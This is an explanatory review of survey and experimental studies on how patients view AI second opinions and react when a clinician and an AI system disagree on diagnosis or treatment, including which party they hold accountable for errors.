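Many patients welcome a second opinion from software but want a doctor to remain involved. Fransen, Kwee and colleagues (2024), in *Patient perspectives on the use of artificial intelligence in prostate cancer diagnosis*, surveyed 212 men awaiting a prostate scan. If a radiologist had read the scan first, 79% wanted a second opinion from a computer, and 91% wanted one from a radiologist if the computer had read it first. Only 15% would let the computer decide alone when it was highly certain, but 52% would accept it if it outperformed a radiologist.

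The men surveyed could choose more than one party to hold accountable for a computer's misdiagnosis, and 76% chose the hospital, 70% the radiologist and 55% the program's developer. So most of them spread responsibility more widely than the professional guidance does.

In *Use and Control of Artificial Intelligence in Patients Across the Medical Workflow*, Lennartz, Dratsch and colleagues (2021) asked 229 patients at a German hospital whose diagnosis should prevail when a physician and an AI disagree. About 67% chose the physician and 3% the AI, while 25% were undecided and the rest did not answer. The paper's summary reports 96% for the physician because it excludes patients who chose neither. The survey took place in early 2020, before most people had used a language model.

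Some patients don't think software can give a second opinion. Maris, Koçar and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical use of artificial intelligence to prevent sudden cardiac death*, interviewed 24 people with heart conditions or implanted defibrillators, devices that correct a dangerous heartbeat. One compared an AI system's output to a blood test, calling it "more of an addition than a second opinion". He thought a second opinion had to come from another doctor or scientist. The researchers interpret this as a point about who can bear moral responsibility. Others thought AI could serve as a second opinion. One woman, who had come to doubt whether she had needed her defibrillator, would have liked a system to "counter the doctor's convictions a little bit".

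Patients' reactions to a specific disagreement may differ from their general preferences. In *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher asked 1,606 American adults to imagine receiving the results of a lung scan. When the radiologist advised waiting six months for another scan but the AI recommended more tests immediately, 47.9% chose to wait. When the AI agreed that waiting was safe, 63.3% chose to wait, almost the same as when the radiologist had used no AI.

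In the opposite case, when the radiologist wanted more tests than the AI, 64.5% of participants followed the radiologist. So they seem to have been wary of missing a cancer rather than inclined to believe the AI over the doctor. A radiologist who overrules an AI's warning therefore risks losing her patient's confidence as well as being sued, even if she is right.

A disagreement can also affect how patients see the doctor. *When AI Disagrees* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 135 American adults in which a language model played a doctor leading a session on managing stress. The "doctor" then offered to consult an AI assistant, which either agreed or disagreed with the recommended therapy. Disagreement made the medical advice seem more uncertain, which lowered trust in the doctor. Agreement made the recommendation more credible but made the doctor seem lazier.

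These effects appeared when participants perceived the simulated doctor as more human-like. No real doctor took part, so patients who know their physician may react differently. Tutella's university press release, *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* (2026), attributes the impression of laziness to disagreement, which conflicts with the paper's summary.

Tutella also quotes the researchers' advice on how to tell patients about a disagreement. Chen suggests the doctor could say that one of her tools has highlighted a few points worth exploring. That might keep a patient calm, but it could also hide that the tool recommended something different. Sundar, another researcher, suggests explaining why the system's recommendation might differ, for example because its data came mostly from people unlike the patient. This gives the patient a reason to weigh, provided the doctor has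 checked that it is true.
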